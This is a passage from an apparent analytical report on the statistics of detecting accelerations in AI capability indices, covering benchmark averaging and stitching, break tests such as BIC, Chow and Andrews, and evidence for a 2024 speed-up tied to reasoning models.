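The second term shrinks as the number of benchmarks grows, but the first does not. The table gives the standard deviation of the average as a multiple of s, the standard deviation for a single benchmark.

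| Number of benchmarks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 38 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

With independent noise, 38 benchmarks reduce the standard deviation to about a sixth of a single benchmark's. With a correlation of only 0.2, they reduce it to 0.47 of a single benchmark's, and no number of benchmarks would get it below 0.45. The row for seven benchmarks is closer to practice, because the models in Ho and colleagues' data had about seven scores each on average. At a correlation of 0.2, going from seven benchmarks to 38 would reduce the noise by only about a sixth.

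Noise is shared when one testing condition, such as how long testers let a model reason, affects many scores at once. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest. If testers ran one model at full effort and its successor at a lower setting, most components could drop together. Graders can also affect many scores at once. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis upgraded the AI models that grade some of its tests, and scores rose slightly.

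Shared noise is also hard to notice. If a generous setup raises a model's score by 5 points on every benchmark, the scores are still consistent and the model looks more capable. The error bars on the ECI do not include this noise, because Epoch AI's formulas treat the errors on different benchmarks as independent once capability is known. A bias that affects every model equally doesn't distort a trend, but one that begins in a particular month can look like a break.

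### Breaks in only some of the benchmarks

Averaging also dilutes breaks that affect only a few benchmarks. If an index has ten equally weighted components rising at the same rate, doubling the slope of one raises the slope of the index by only 10%. That component's slope would have to increase elevenfold to double the slope of the index. Under the same assumption of equal rates, the slope of the Artificial Analysis index would rise by 25% if the slopes of both coding tests doubled, and by 5% if only the slope of GDP.pdf doubled.

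Combining benchmarks makes a trend break easier to see only if it reduces the noise more than the signal. An average of ten benchmarks with independent noise has 0.32 times the noise of a single one. If all ten speed up together, the average keeps the full signal, and the break stands out about three times as clearly as on one benchmark. If only one speeds up, the signal falls to a tenth, and the break stands out about a third as clearly as on that benchmark alone. The average does better than a single affected benchmark only if at least four of the ten speed up, or at least six if the noise has a correlation of 0.2 between benchmarks. This comparison favors the single benchmark, since an observer rarely knows in advance which one to watch.

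In a stitched index, the amount of dilution can vary from model to model. Suppose progress speeds up only in mathematics. A new model will appear to benefit much more if half of its scores come from mathematics benchmarks than if only one in ten does. Part of the movement in the index then comes from which tests people happened to run.

Trend breaks can also occur at different times in different benchmarks. Suppose an index averages ten benchmarks that each rise by 10 points a year, and every three months another one switches abruptly to 20 points a year. The index rises by 10 points in the year before the first switch, then by 12.5, 16.5, 19.75 and finally 20 points a year. Its slope changes gradually over more than two years, even though each benchmark changed abruptly. If an analyst extends the old and new straight lines, they cross 13.5 months after the first switch, when none of the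 ten benchmarks changed pace. This method gives the correct total change in slope, but the date is only the average of the ten switch dates and could mislead anyone who looks for a cause in that month.

### A longer series

Unlike an average of a fixed set of tests, a stitched series can outlast all of its original tests. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different steepness, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the leading models would cross that range in 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. The ECI already covers more than either range, with 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2, and it reaches back to GPT-4.

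A longer series, however, needs more links. If a comparison between an old and a new model passes through four links, each with an independent error of 1 point, the combined error is about 2 points. These errors most affect comparisons between models far apart in the series, so two models from the same year can be easy to rank while the pace of progress over several years remains uncertain.

Stitching also cannot fill in years with little data. Ho and colleagues based their main results on models from 2023 onward because few earlier models had enough scores. They estimated that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, but adding about 100 earlier scores lowered the estimate to 0.42. Even after 2023, the frontier has long gaps. Bogaart and colleagues note that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. The frontier has only one point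 for that year, regardless of how many benchmarks GPT-4 was tested on.

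## How well can a break be detected in an index?

Combining benchmarks can make a series less noisy, but an analyst still has to decide whether a bend in it is real. Two connected straight lines always fit a series at least as well as one, even if the series has no break. A break test therefore checks whether the second line improves the fit by more than chance would.

### One line or two

To test for a break in an index with 12 record-setting models, an analyst first fits a single straight line, which requires two numbers, a starting level and a slope. The residual sum of squares (RSS) measures how badly the line fits by adding up the squared gaps between the models' scores and the line. The analyst then fits two lines that meet at a break date, trying every possible date and keeping the one with the smallest RSS. This adds a second slope and the date, for a total of four numbers.

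Like the AIC that Krakauer used to compare curves, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes extra numbers, and lower values are better:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n)

n is the number of models and k is the number of fitted quantities. Suppose that, with 12 models, the RSS is 0.060 for one line and 0.036 for two. The BIC is then −58.6 for one line and −59.8 for two, so the fit with a break is slightly better. With 12 models, a break lowers the BIC whenever it reduces the RSS by more than 34%. With 50 models, a reduction of about 14% is enough.

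This penalty is too lenient because it treats the break date as one ordinary unknown quantity, even though the analyst picked the best of many dates. Kim and Kim (2015), in *Consistent model selection in segmented line regression*, note that the usual BIC tends to find too many breaks and propose a harsher penalty, equivalent to adding one more unknown quantity per line segment. Under that penalty, the RSS in the example would have to fall by 46% to justify a break. It falls by less, so the single line would be chosen.

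Another approach is to test each curve on data not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, including a single line, a line with one possible break and five curves that accelerate smoothly. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its prediction errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Extra parameters don't automatically help in this test, because a curve that fits noise usually predicts badly.

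However, this takes time. Epoch AI's predictions for the ECI started from June 2024, so its April 2026 analysis had fewer than four separate six-month periods to use. To see how stable the ranking of curves was, Epoch AI dropped observations in turn and checked whether a different curve ranked first. It calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test.

### The cost of searching for the date

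If the analyst knows the possible break date in advance, the standard tool is the Chow test. It fits separate lines before and after that date and calculates how much better they fit the data than a single line does. By convention, the analyst accepts a break if noise alone would produce an improvement at least that large less than 5% of the time.

Searching across many possible break dates makes it more likely that noise alone will produce a large improvement. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large the biggest statistic in such a search is likely to be when there is no break. The table shows the corrected values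 that this statistic must exceed at the 5% level, from Andrews (2003), which has the same title.

| Dates searched | One coefficient may change | Two coefficients may change |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 20% of the series | 6.40 | 9.13 |
| Middle 40% | 7.47 | 10.34 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

To detect a break, an analyst who searches the middle 70% of a series, the usual choice, needs a test statistic about twice as large as an analyst who checks a single date. These thresholds apply to long series whose explanatory variables do not drift over time. A time trend drifts, so testing for a change of slope requires different ones.

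Small samples cause further false alarms. In *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tested a model of US economic growth on about 200 quarterly observations. Standard theory gave a p-value of 0.008, meaning that noise alone would produce such a large statistic less than 1% of the time. Hansen then ran the same search on many simulated series without a break. This method, called a bootstrap, gave a p-value of 0.106, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant. An AI frontier may have only about 20 observations.

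Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) applied this kind of test to AI models in *TasteVal*. Their benchmark measures how well a model designs experiments, compared with human experts. They tested for a break at every release date with at least three models on each side, then repeated the search on 3,000 simulated series without a break. On one metric, how efficiently a model uses computing time, the largest statistic was 26.5 (p < 0.001), at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

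The other metric is the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time. Its largest statistic fell on the same date but was only 7.2, with a p-value of 0.12. With 17 models, an ordinary Chow test, which assumes the date was fixed in advance, would have given the same statistic a p-value of about 0.01. A researcher who searched for the date but used the ordinary test would therefore have reported a break with some confidence.

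Repeating the test whenever a new model comes out creates still more chances for a false alarm. Climate researchers have the same problem when they test whether global warming has sped up. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) repeated a test each month as the record grew, 432 times in all, and used a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Although all five datasets in the study track global temperature, the test first detected an acceleration in mid-2023 in one, in late 2023 in another and in mid-2024 in a third, and it had found none in the other two by the end of 2025.

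Break tests also work badly at the end of a series, where a safety monitor most needs them. If the test places a break just before the last model, it fits the new trend line to a single score, so the line always fits perfectly. Analysts therefore usually exclude breaks in the first and last 15% of the series. In a three-year series, this means the test cannot detect a break in the last five months. Hansen describes a test for recent breaks that compares the errors in the latest stretch with those in earlier stretches of the same length. That test needs enough earlier stretches, and a short frontier series has few.

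### Several breaks, or a smooth curve

An index that covers several years may contain more than one break. Bai and Perron (1998) developed tests for this case in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*. In their sequential method, the analyst tests for one break, splits the series at that break, and repeats the test on each part until it detects no more.

According to Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, this method usually estimates the number of breaks better than criteria such as the BIC. But it can stop too early, because a test for a single break may miss both changes if progress speeds up and later returns to its old pace. Casini and Perron therefore recommend starting with a test that allows any number of breaks up to a limit such as five. They also warn that when a trend line has two breaks, a search for one may not find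 the date of either. But even two breaks are hard to estimate with 12 models, since three connected lines require six fitted numbers.

The opposite problem is finding a break in a series that only accelerates smoothly. Vera-Valdés proves that, given enough data, a break test will make this mistake. For example, if the slope increases by the same amount every year and the data are evenly spaced, the best-fitting break is always at the midpoint. A series that starts in January 2022 would seem to break in January 2024 if it ended in January 2026, and in January 2025 if it ended in January 2028. An estimated break date that keeps moving later as data arrive may therefore mean that there is no break. Analysts can also test directly for curvature, as Vera-Valdés does, or include smooth curves among the models they compare, as Epoch AI did.

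Even if a break is real, its date can be very uncertain. For Hansen's growth model, the 90% interval for the date was three years wide with one method and 30 years wide with another. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and test runs, the break in computing efficiency fell on the original date in only 48% of cases, though most of the others were at nearby releases. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a similar check on METR's time horizons, which repeatedly removed a random 20% of the record-setting models and fitted the two lines again. Half of the estimated dates fell between February and May 2024, but the middle 90% stretched back to the start of 2023. A date this uncertain can't show which new training method caused a change.

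### How soon a new slope can be measured

After a break, an analyst needs enough new models to estimate the new slope. If n models are evenly spaced over T years and their scores have a standard deviation of s around the line, the standard error of the slope is about

√(12s²/(nT²))

The 12 appears because evenly spaced dates over T years have a variance of about T²/12. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rises by about 0.55 units per year, so doubling the pace would add another 0.55. The table shows the standard error, in units per year, if testers evaluate 40 models a year.

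| Time since the break | Models | Noise of 0.05 | Noise of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 6 months | 20 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 1 year | 40 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

After three months with low noise, the change in slope is 2.5 times the standard error, which is just enough to notice. With four times the noise, the standard error is larger than the change, and the analyst has to wait about two and a half times as long for the same precision. If the analyst knows the date of the break and can rule out a jump, the standard error is half as large, because the new line has to start where the old one ended.

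The formula also implies that the waiting time is proportional to s^(2/3) if models arrive at a steady rate. Averaging seven benchmarks whose noise has a correlation of 0.2 reduces the noise to 0.56 times that of a single benchmark, so the average reaches the same precision in about two-thirds of the time. If only half of the benchmarks speed up, the average dilutes the speedup and takes about 8% longer than one of the affected benchmarks would.

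### What simulations found

Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data in which they knew the true break. In a typical setup, they created 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty and 600 models spread at random over ten years, whose capability rose linearly until 2027 and faster after that. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%. They then estimated every model's capability by stitching, fitted two lines to the frontier and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the new slope to the old one exceeded a threshold.

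The simulations covered accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, noise from half to four times a baseline level, and cases where either all models or only a quarter of them sped up. At the baseline noise level, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average at the highest noise level as at the lowest, close to the factor of 8^(2/3) = 4 that the formula predicts. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when a quarter did.

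The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time. According to the formula, an eightfold acceleration should take only about a quarter as long to detect as a doubling, because the slope changes by seven times as much. The effect may have been small because noise alone often pushed the ratio over the threshold, so that some early detections had little to do with the acceleration.

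The method raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated series without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise level and the length of the observation period. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in pace. With a 38% false-positive rate, the forecaster should raise that estimate only to about 23% after an alarm, even if the method never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

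On real data, Ho and colleagues counted a break only if the slope at least doubled. This fixed threshold would exclude the 90% acceleration in April 2024 reported in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If the simulations used the same threshold, a true doubling would lie exactly on it, and random error in the estimate would determine whether it was detected.

The simulations were also simpler than reality. Each model had a single true capability, so no model could be strong in coding and weak in mathematics. The pace of progress changed abruptly on one date, whereas Ho and colleagues acknowledge in a summary of the study that real accelerations may be more continuous. The noise was independent across models. The formula in the study's appendix leaves out the noise in capability after the break, and if the code did the same, the new slope was easier to measure than it would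 be in practice. The simulations included 60 models a year, each tested on about seven benchmarks. The finding that a doubling can be detected within three months therefore applies to favorable conditions.

### Why frontier series are harder

The real frontier has far fewer points. Epoch AI lists four record-setting reasoning models for the seven months from September 2024 to April 2025. Their 90% intervals are about 3 to 5 ECI points wide, but the last two records raised the frontier by only 2.0 and 2.4 points. If two records are three months apart and each has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the slope between them is 8.5 points a year, which is more than the difference between Epoch's slopes of 6 and 14 points a year. With six records spread over a year, the error falls to about 2 points a year, and the two slopes are easy to tell apart.

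Keeping only record-setters also biases the series, because a model is more likely to set a record if its score is too high by chance. Suppose four models released two months apart have true scores of 140, 142, 144 and 146, but the second is measured at 145. The third model then sets no record. The frontier becomes 140, 145 and 146, so progress seems to slow sharply after the second model, although it was steady. Testing more models can also raise the frontier. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 models will typically be about 0.7 points higher than the best of ten, even if the average model is no better.

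Releases also come in clusters. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 set records 16 days apart, after more than three months without a new record. If every release counts equally, a busy month has more influence on the line than a quiet one.

Neighboring points are not independent either. Successive models from one company often share training data and methods, so if an index score is too high for one model, it may be too high for the next. In a long series where neighboring errors have a correlation of 0.5, fading with distance, the standard error of a slope is about 1.7 times what the formula gives. Casini and Perron warn that strongly correlated errors can make break tests unreliable. For this reason, Vera-Valdés had to raise the threshold for a test statistic from the usual 1.96 to about 2.5.

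To guard against some of these problems, Epoch AI prepared each of its series in four ways.

| Version | Data points | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Models that beat every earlier one | Favors lucky scores, and busy periods count more |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Depends on how companies name their models |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, repeated every day until a new record | Turns a few models into hundreds of points |
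| Daily interpolated | A straight line from each record to the next, read off daily | Uses the next record before its release |

The named releases include models that set no record, which reduces the bias toward lucky scores. The daily versions give each month equal weight. Epoch AI added interpolation because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. For the two versions based on releases, it calculated prediction errors both per release and per day. Its main conclusions held in all four versions.

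The daily versions contain no more information than the records themselves, however, so a test that treats each day as a new observation will greatly overstate the evidence for a break. Twelve records over three years become about 1,100 daily values, and the reduction in RSS needed for a break to have the lower BIC falls from 34% to just over 1%. Epoch AI used BIC to choose between one line and two in every version, but it ranked the resulting curves by their predictions, which partly protects against this error. It checked the stability of the daily results by removing blocks of 10% of the data rather than single days. The interpolated version also can't provide a live warning, because the line to the next record can't be drawn until a model sets that record.

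### Is an index better than its parts at revealing breaks?

Researchers could answer this question directly by running the same detector on an index and on each of its component benchmarks, but no one seems to have published such a comparison. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis comes closest. It applied the same procedure to the ECI and to an index built from a single benchmark, WeirdML V2, and found an acceleration in the ECI but not in WeirdML. But the WeirdML series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the procedure had little chance of finding a break there.

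A fair comparison would also need equal false-alarm rates. A detector that raises a false alarm on 40% of steady index series but 10% of steady benchmark series will seem to find breaks sooner in the index, even if the index is no more informative. Researchers could prevent this by simulating steady progress for each series, with its actual release dates and noise, and setting each threshold so that 5% of the simulations trigger an alarm. They could then add breaks of known size to the simulations and measure how long the detector takes to find them in each series.

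## Did an index reveal a break in 2024 that single benchmarks missed?

In December 2025, two analyses of stitched indices found that the pace of AI progress had almost doubled in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found the change on their own capability scale, and Epoch AI found it in the ECI. The two results are not independent, because the ECI builds on Ho and colleagues' method and both analyses use benchmark scores collected by Epoch AI.

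### How large the break was

The frontier on Ho and colleagues' scale rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, narrowly short of the doubling they required. When they added the sparse scores from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

Epoch AI used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and fitted two connected lines for each. It then resampled the data 2,000 times and repeated the fit to see how much the results depended on particular models.

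| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (ECI points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (ECI points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The fit with a break had a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for a single line. If both were equally plausible beforehand, the difference gives odds of about 6 to 1 in favor of a break. The reported values imply that adding the second line reduced the RSS by about 42%. With 17 records, a break needs a reduction of 28% under the usual BIC and 39% under Kim and Kim's harsher penalty, so this one passes both, the second narrowly. In about a fifth of the resampled datasets, a single line had the lower BIC.

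The estimated slope before the break is less well supported than the slope after it. Only six of the 17 records precede April 2024, and four of those six fall within about three months in the winter of 2021–22. One of the four, GPT-3.5, has a 90% interval from 104 to 122 points. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, but says its conclusions do not change much without them.

In a later analysis, using data from September 2026, Epoch AI left out models from before 2023 and sorted the rest by type. The slopes were 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models. The ratio between them is more than 2, higher than in the earlier analysis, but it compares two kinds of model rather than two periods. The two lines overlap for more than five months, from the first reasoning models in September 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

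### Epoch AI's comparison of four measures

The December analysis compared a trend with a break only against a single straight line, so it could not rule out a smooth acceleration. In April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader study that tested eight curves on four measures of capability.

| Measure | Content | End of the first fitting period |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Dozens of benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 added | June 2024 |
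| Time horizon | METR's software tasks, on a logarithmic scale | January 2024 |
| Mathematics index | Questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | September 2024 |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 |

Epoch AI built the last two measures itself by applying item response theory to results on individual questions. For WeirdML, it first corrected the scores for guessing and for questions on which even a perfect model could not score 100%.

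The eight curves describe different ways the pace of progress could change. In the formulas, y is the measure, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are numbers to estimate.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for each kind of model | Different for reasoning models, with a possible jump |
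| One possible break | One line or two, chosen by BIC | Changes at most once |
| Logarithmic acceleration | a + t(b + c ln t) | Increases ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Increases by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Increases, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Increases by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

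Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted the six months after each fitting period. The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. It showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, which also improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also performed well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate of growth. Forecasts depend on the choice of curve, because a straight line and a hyperbola can fit the same three years and then diverge without limit.

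The agreement of the three measures is weaker evidence than it seems because two of them share benchmarks. The ECI contains MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which also make up much of the mathematics index. Only the time horizon comes from a separate collection of tasks. Separating reasoning models from the rest also depends on hindsight. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn a separate line for them because OpenAI had not yet released any.

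A single straight line gave the best predictions on the WeirdML index, and Epoch AI offers two possible reasons. The first is that progress on WeirdML may not have sped up, because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. The second is that the index covers only a short period before reasoning models.

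These explanations have different implications for the ECI, which includes WeirdML. If the restricted conditions explain the result, the acceleration is partly limited to tasks in which a model can use tools and try many times. The result isn't evidence against a general acceleration if it is due to the short record. Epoch AI warns against generalizing too far. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. This makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

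### What single benchmarks could have shown

Someone who followed only individual benchmarks in 2024 would have had few chances to notice the break. The table covers five benchmarks that AI developers often cite. The release dates come mostly from Ho and colleagues' list, and the scores from the developers' announcements.

| Benchmark | Released | Frontier in spring 2024 | Could it have registered the change? |
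|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | About 87% | Hardly, because it was close to its ceiling |
| MATH Level 5 | March 2021 | Middle of the range | Yes, but only for a short time |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | About 50% | Yes, but it had almost no earlier record |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Did not exist | Only if testers ran older models on it later |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | Did not exist | No, because older models solve almost none of it |

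On MMLU, GPT-4 scored about 86% in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus about 87% a year later. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the benchmark as saturated. MMLU's realistic ceiling is in the low or middle 90s, so the best models had only a few points left to gain, however fast they improved.

MATH Level 5 contains the hardest competition problems in the MATH benchmark. In spring 2024, the best models solved a little over 70% of the full set and fewer of the hardest problems. Scores were therefore on the steep part of the curve, where a change of pace is easiest to see. But reasoning models soon pushed scores close to the maximum, leaving little time to measure a new slope. Of the curves Krakauer fitted to the frontier on the full MATH benchmark, a straight line fitted best, which gives no sign of a break.

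Of the five benchmarks, GPQA Diamond was the best placed to show a break. Anthropic reported scores of about 36% for GPT-4 and 50% for Claude 3 Opus, and OpenAI later reported about 76% for o1, its reasoning model released in December 2024. Measured by release date, scores rose about 15 points a year up to Claude 3 Opus and about 32 points a year after it. Part of that difference arises because percentage scores tend to rise faster in the middle of the range than near the level of guessing. On a logit scale, which adjusts for this, scores corrected for guessing rose about 1.5 times as fast in the later period. But the benchmark has only 198 questions, and the difference between the two logit slopes is smaller than the standard error from sampling alone, so the results suggest faster progress but don't establish it.

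Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list for the index, 22 came out after the break on 8 April 2024. The other 17 date from 2022 or earlier, except GPQA Diamond. The older benchmarks mainly help estimate the slope before the break, and the newer ones the slope after it. Stitching the benchmarks together connects the two periods, which no single benchmark in the table could do.

The index revealed the break mainly in hindsight. Ho and colleagues found that a forecaster who extended the trend from the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. A stricter test would also leave out every benchmark released after that date. The resulting index would have depended heavily on benchmarks that the best models had almost mastered.

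### What METR's time horizon showed

In March 2025, nine months before the two index analyses, METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but that growth might have sped up in 2024. The doubling time for that year was closer to four months. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into time horizon gives similar doubling times for their own slopes, 6.4 months before the break and 3.3 months after it.

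A single collection of tasks therefore showed signs of the break before the indices did. But METR's collection is unusual because it combines three sets of tasks that take skilled humans anywhere from seconds to many hours, so it can measure models on both sides of the break.

The early evidence was mixed. When METR's researchers left out the shortest tasks, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By these estimates, most of the acceleration came in 2025, a year later than in the ECI.

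METR revised its task set in January 2026, expanding it from 170 to 228 tasks and doubling the number that take humans eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the trends before and after the revision.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

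Growth since 2023 appears about 26% faster on the revised tasks, although the models were mostly the same. Estimates fell for older models (from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 for one version of GPT-4) and rose for newer ones (from 138 minutes to 214 for GPT-5). The choice of tasks therefore noticeably affects the size of any acceleration, but both sets of tasks show faster growth in the later periods. The growth estimate for the whole period did not change, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

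In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly half of the seven months that METR first reported. Their estimate is longer than the 89 days in the table, but they used new, harder tasks, so the difference does not show that progress has slowed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described even the expanded collection as nearly saturated.

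The human times are another source of error, because METR often had to estimate how long a task would take. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the revised collection, it had timed people on only five. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added this uncertainty to METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the measured times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easier ones. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

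Another distortion affects 2024 in particular. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-estimated how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's original data, the frontier time horizon rose through the upper part of this range in 2024 and reached 39 minutes in December.

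Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may have come from this stretch. But the faster pace continued after models passed 30 minutes, on tasks where progress was harder, and it should have slowed there if this stretch explained all of the acceleration. The horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every four months.

### Why the break comes before reasoning models

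Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the fitted break in the ECI comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. The 90% interval for the break date also ends before the release, in August. Either something else changed in the spring, or the estimated date is too early.

The method could easily date the break too early, because Epoch AI required its two lines to meet at the break. Reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope, and connected lines can fit a jump only by bending before it. In Epoch AI's later analysis, the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the other. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model was released. The fitted date of 8 April lies between that meeting point and the release.

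One record in the December 2025 data also seems to have had the wrong date. Epoch AI listed Gemini 1.5 Pro with 132.3 points and a release date of 24 May 2024, which made it the highest-scoring model at the time. Epoch AI's later table lists a May version with 127.2 points and a September version with 132.7, so the earlier analysis apparently paired the May date with the September version's score. Without that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have set the next record, with 130.0 points in June. Refitting the 17 records with this change moves the best-fitting break date from 8 April to mid-May.

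The evidence against a September break is also weaker than the interval suggests. Fixing the break at 12 September raises the RSS above that of the best fit by about 15% on the original records and 17% on the corrected ones. With 17 records, a standard test would not reject September on either set. The date is therefore too uncertain to show that the acceleration began before reasoning models.

But other evidence points to a change in the spring. Ordinary models had also begun to improve faster. The table combines ECI scores from Epoch AI's later analysis with METR's original time horizons.

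| Model | Kind | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | March 2023 | 126.2 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | Ordinary | February 2024 | 126.5 | 6 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary | April 2024 | 127.6 | 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | September 2024 | 135.8 | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | Ordinary | October 2024 | 134.3 | 30 minutes |
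| o1 | Reasoning | December 2024 | 142.7 | 39 minutes |

The frontier of non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, close to the 14 points a year of reasoning models. Their average of 6 points a year hides this difference. On METR's tasks, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, almost tripled the time horizon of GPT-4 Turbo within three months, and the October version did better than the first reasoning model. The confidence intervals are wide (9 to 34 minutes for the June version), but reasoning models cannot explain these gains.

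Reinforcement learning may explain both the faster improvement in spring 2024 and the jump in September. Epoch AI acknowledges that its division between reasoning and ordinary models is not clean, because developers made several changes within a few months of each other. They used more reinforcement learning after the first training stage, used more computing power for each answer, and trained models to write out their reasoning. If reinforcement learning began to raise scores before the other two changes did, ordinary models would have started improving faster in the spring, and reasoning models would have added a jump in September. Companies have published too little about how they trained their models in 2024 for outsiders to test this.

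Another explanation is that GPT-4 was so far ahead of earlier models that competitors needed about a year to match it. The frontier was flat during that year, which makes the return to normal progress look like an acceleration. A longer record reduces this problem because it includes the leap to GPT-4 as well as the pause. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, the frontier rose by about 4 points a year between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, while ordinary models gained more than 10 in the following year, so the pause alone would not explain the change. But if GPT-3.5's true score was near the middle of its wide interval, at about 113, the earlier pace was closer to 7 points a year and the acceleration was much smaller.

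The index's scale may also have stretched around this time, which would change both the date and the size of the break. The time horizon uses a different scale, but it doesn't settle the date either. Using METR's data, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, a month after the first reasoning models came out, while a forum analysis of later METR data most often put the break between February and May. Greenblatt's estimates put most of the change in 2025. Several improvements arriving over a year or more would explain these disagreements better than a change of pace on a single date.

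## Could the 2024 break come from the measuring scale?

The slope of an index measures the pace of progress only if equal steps on the scale represent equal steps in capability. If the same improvement adds more points in the upper part of the index, steady progress will seem to speed up when models reach that part. The scale could therefore produce the apparent acceleration in 2024.

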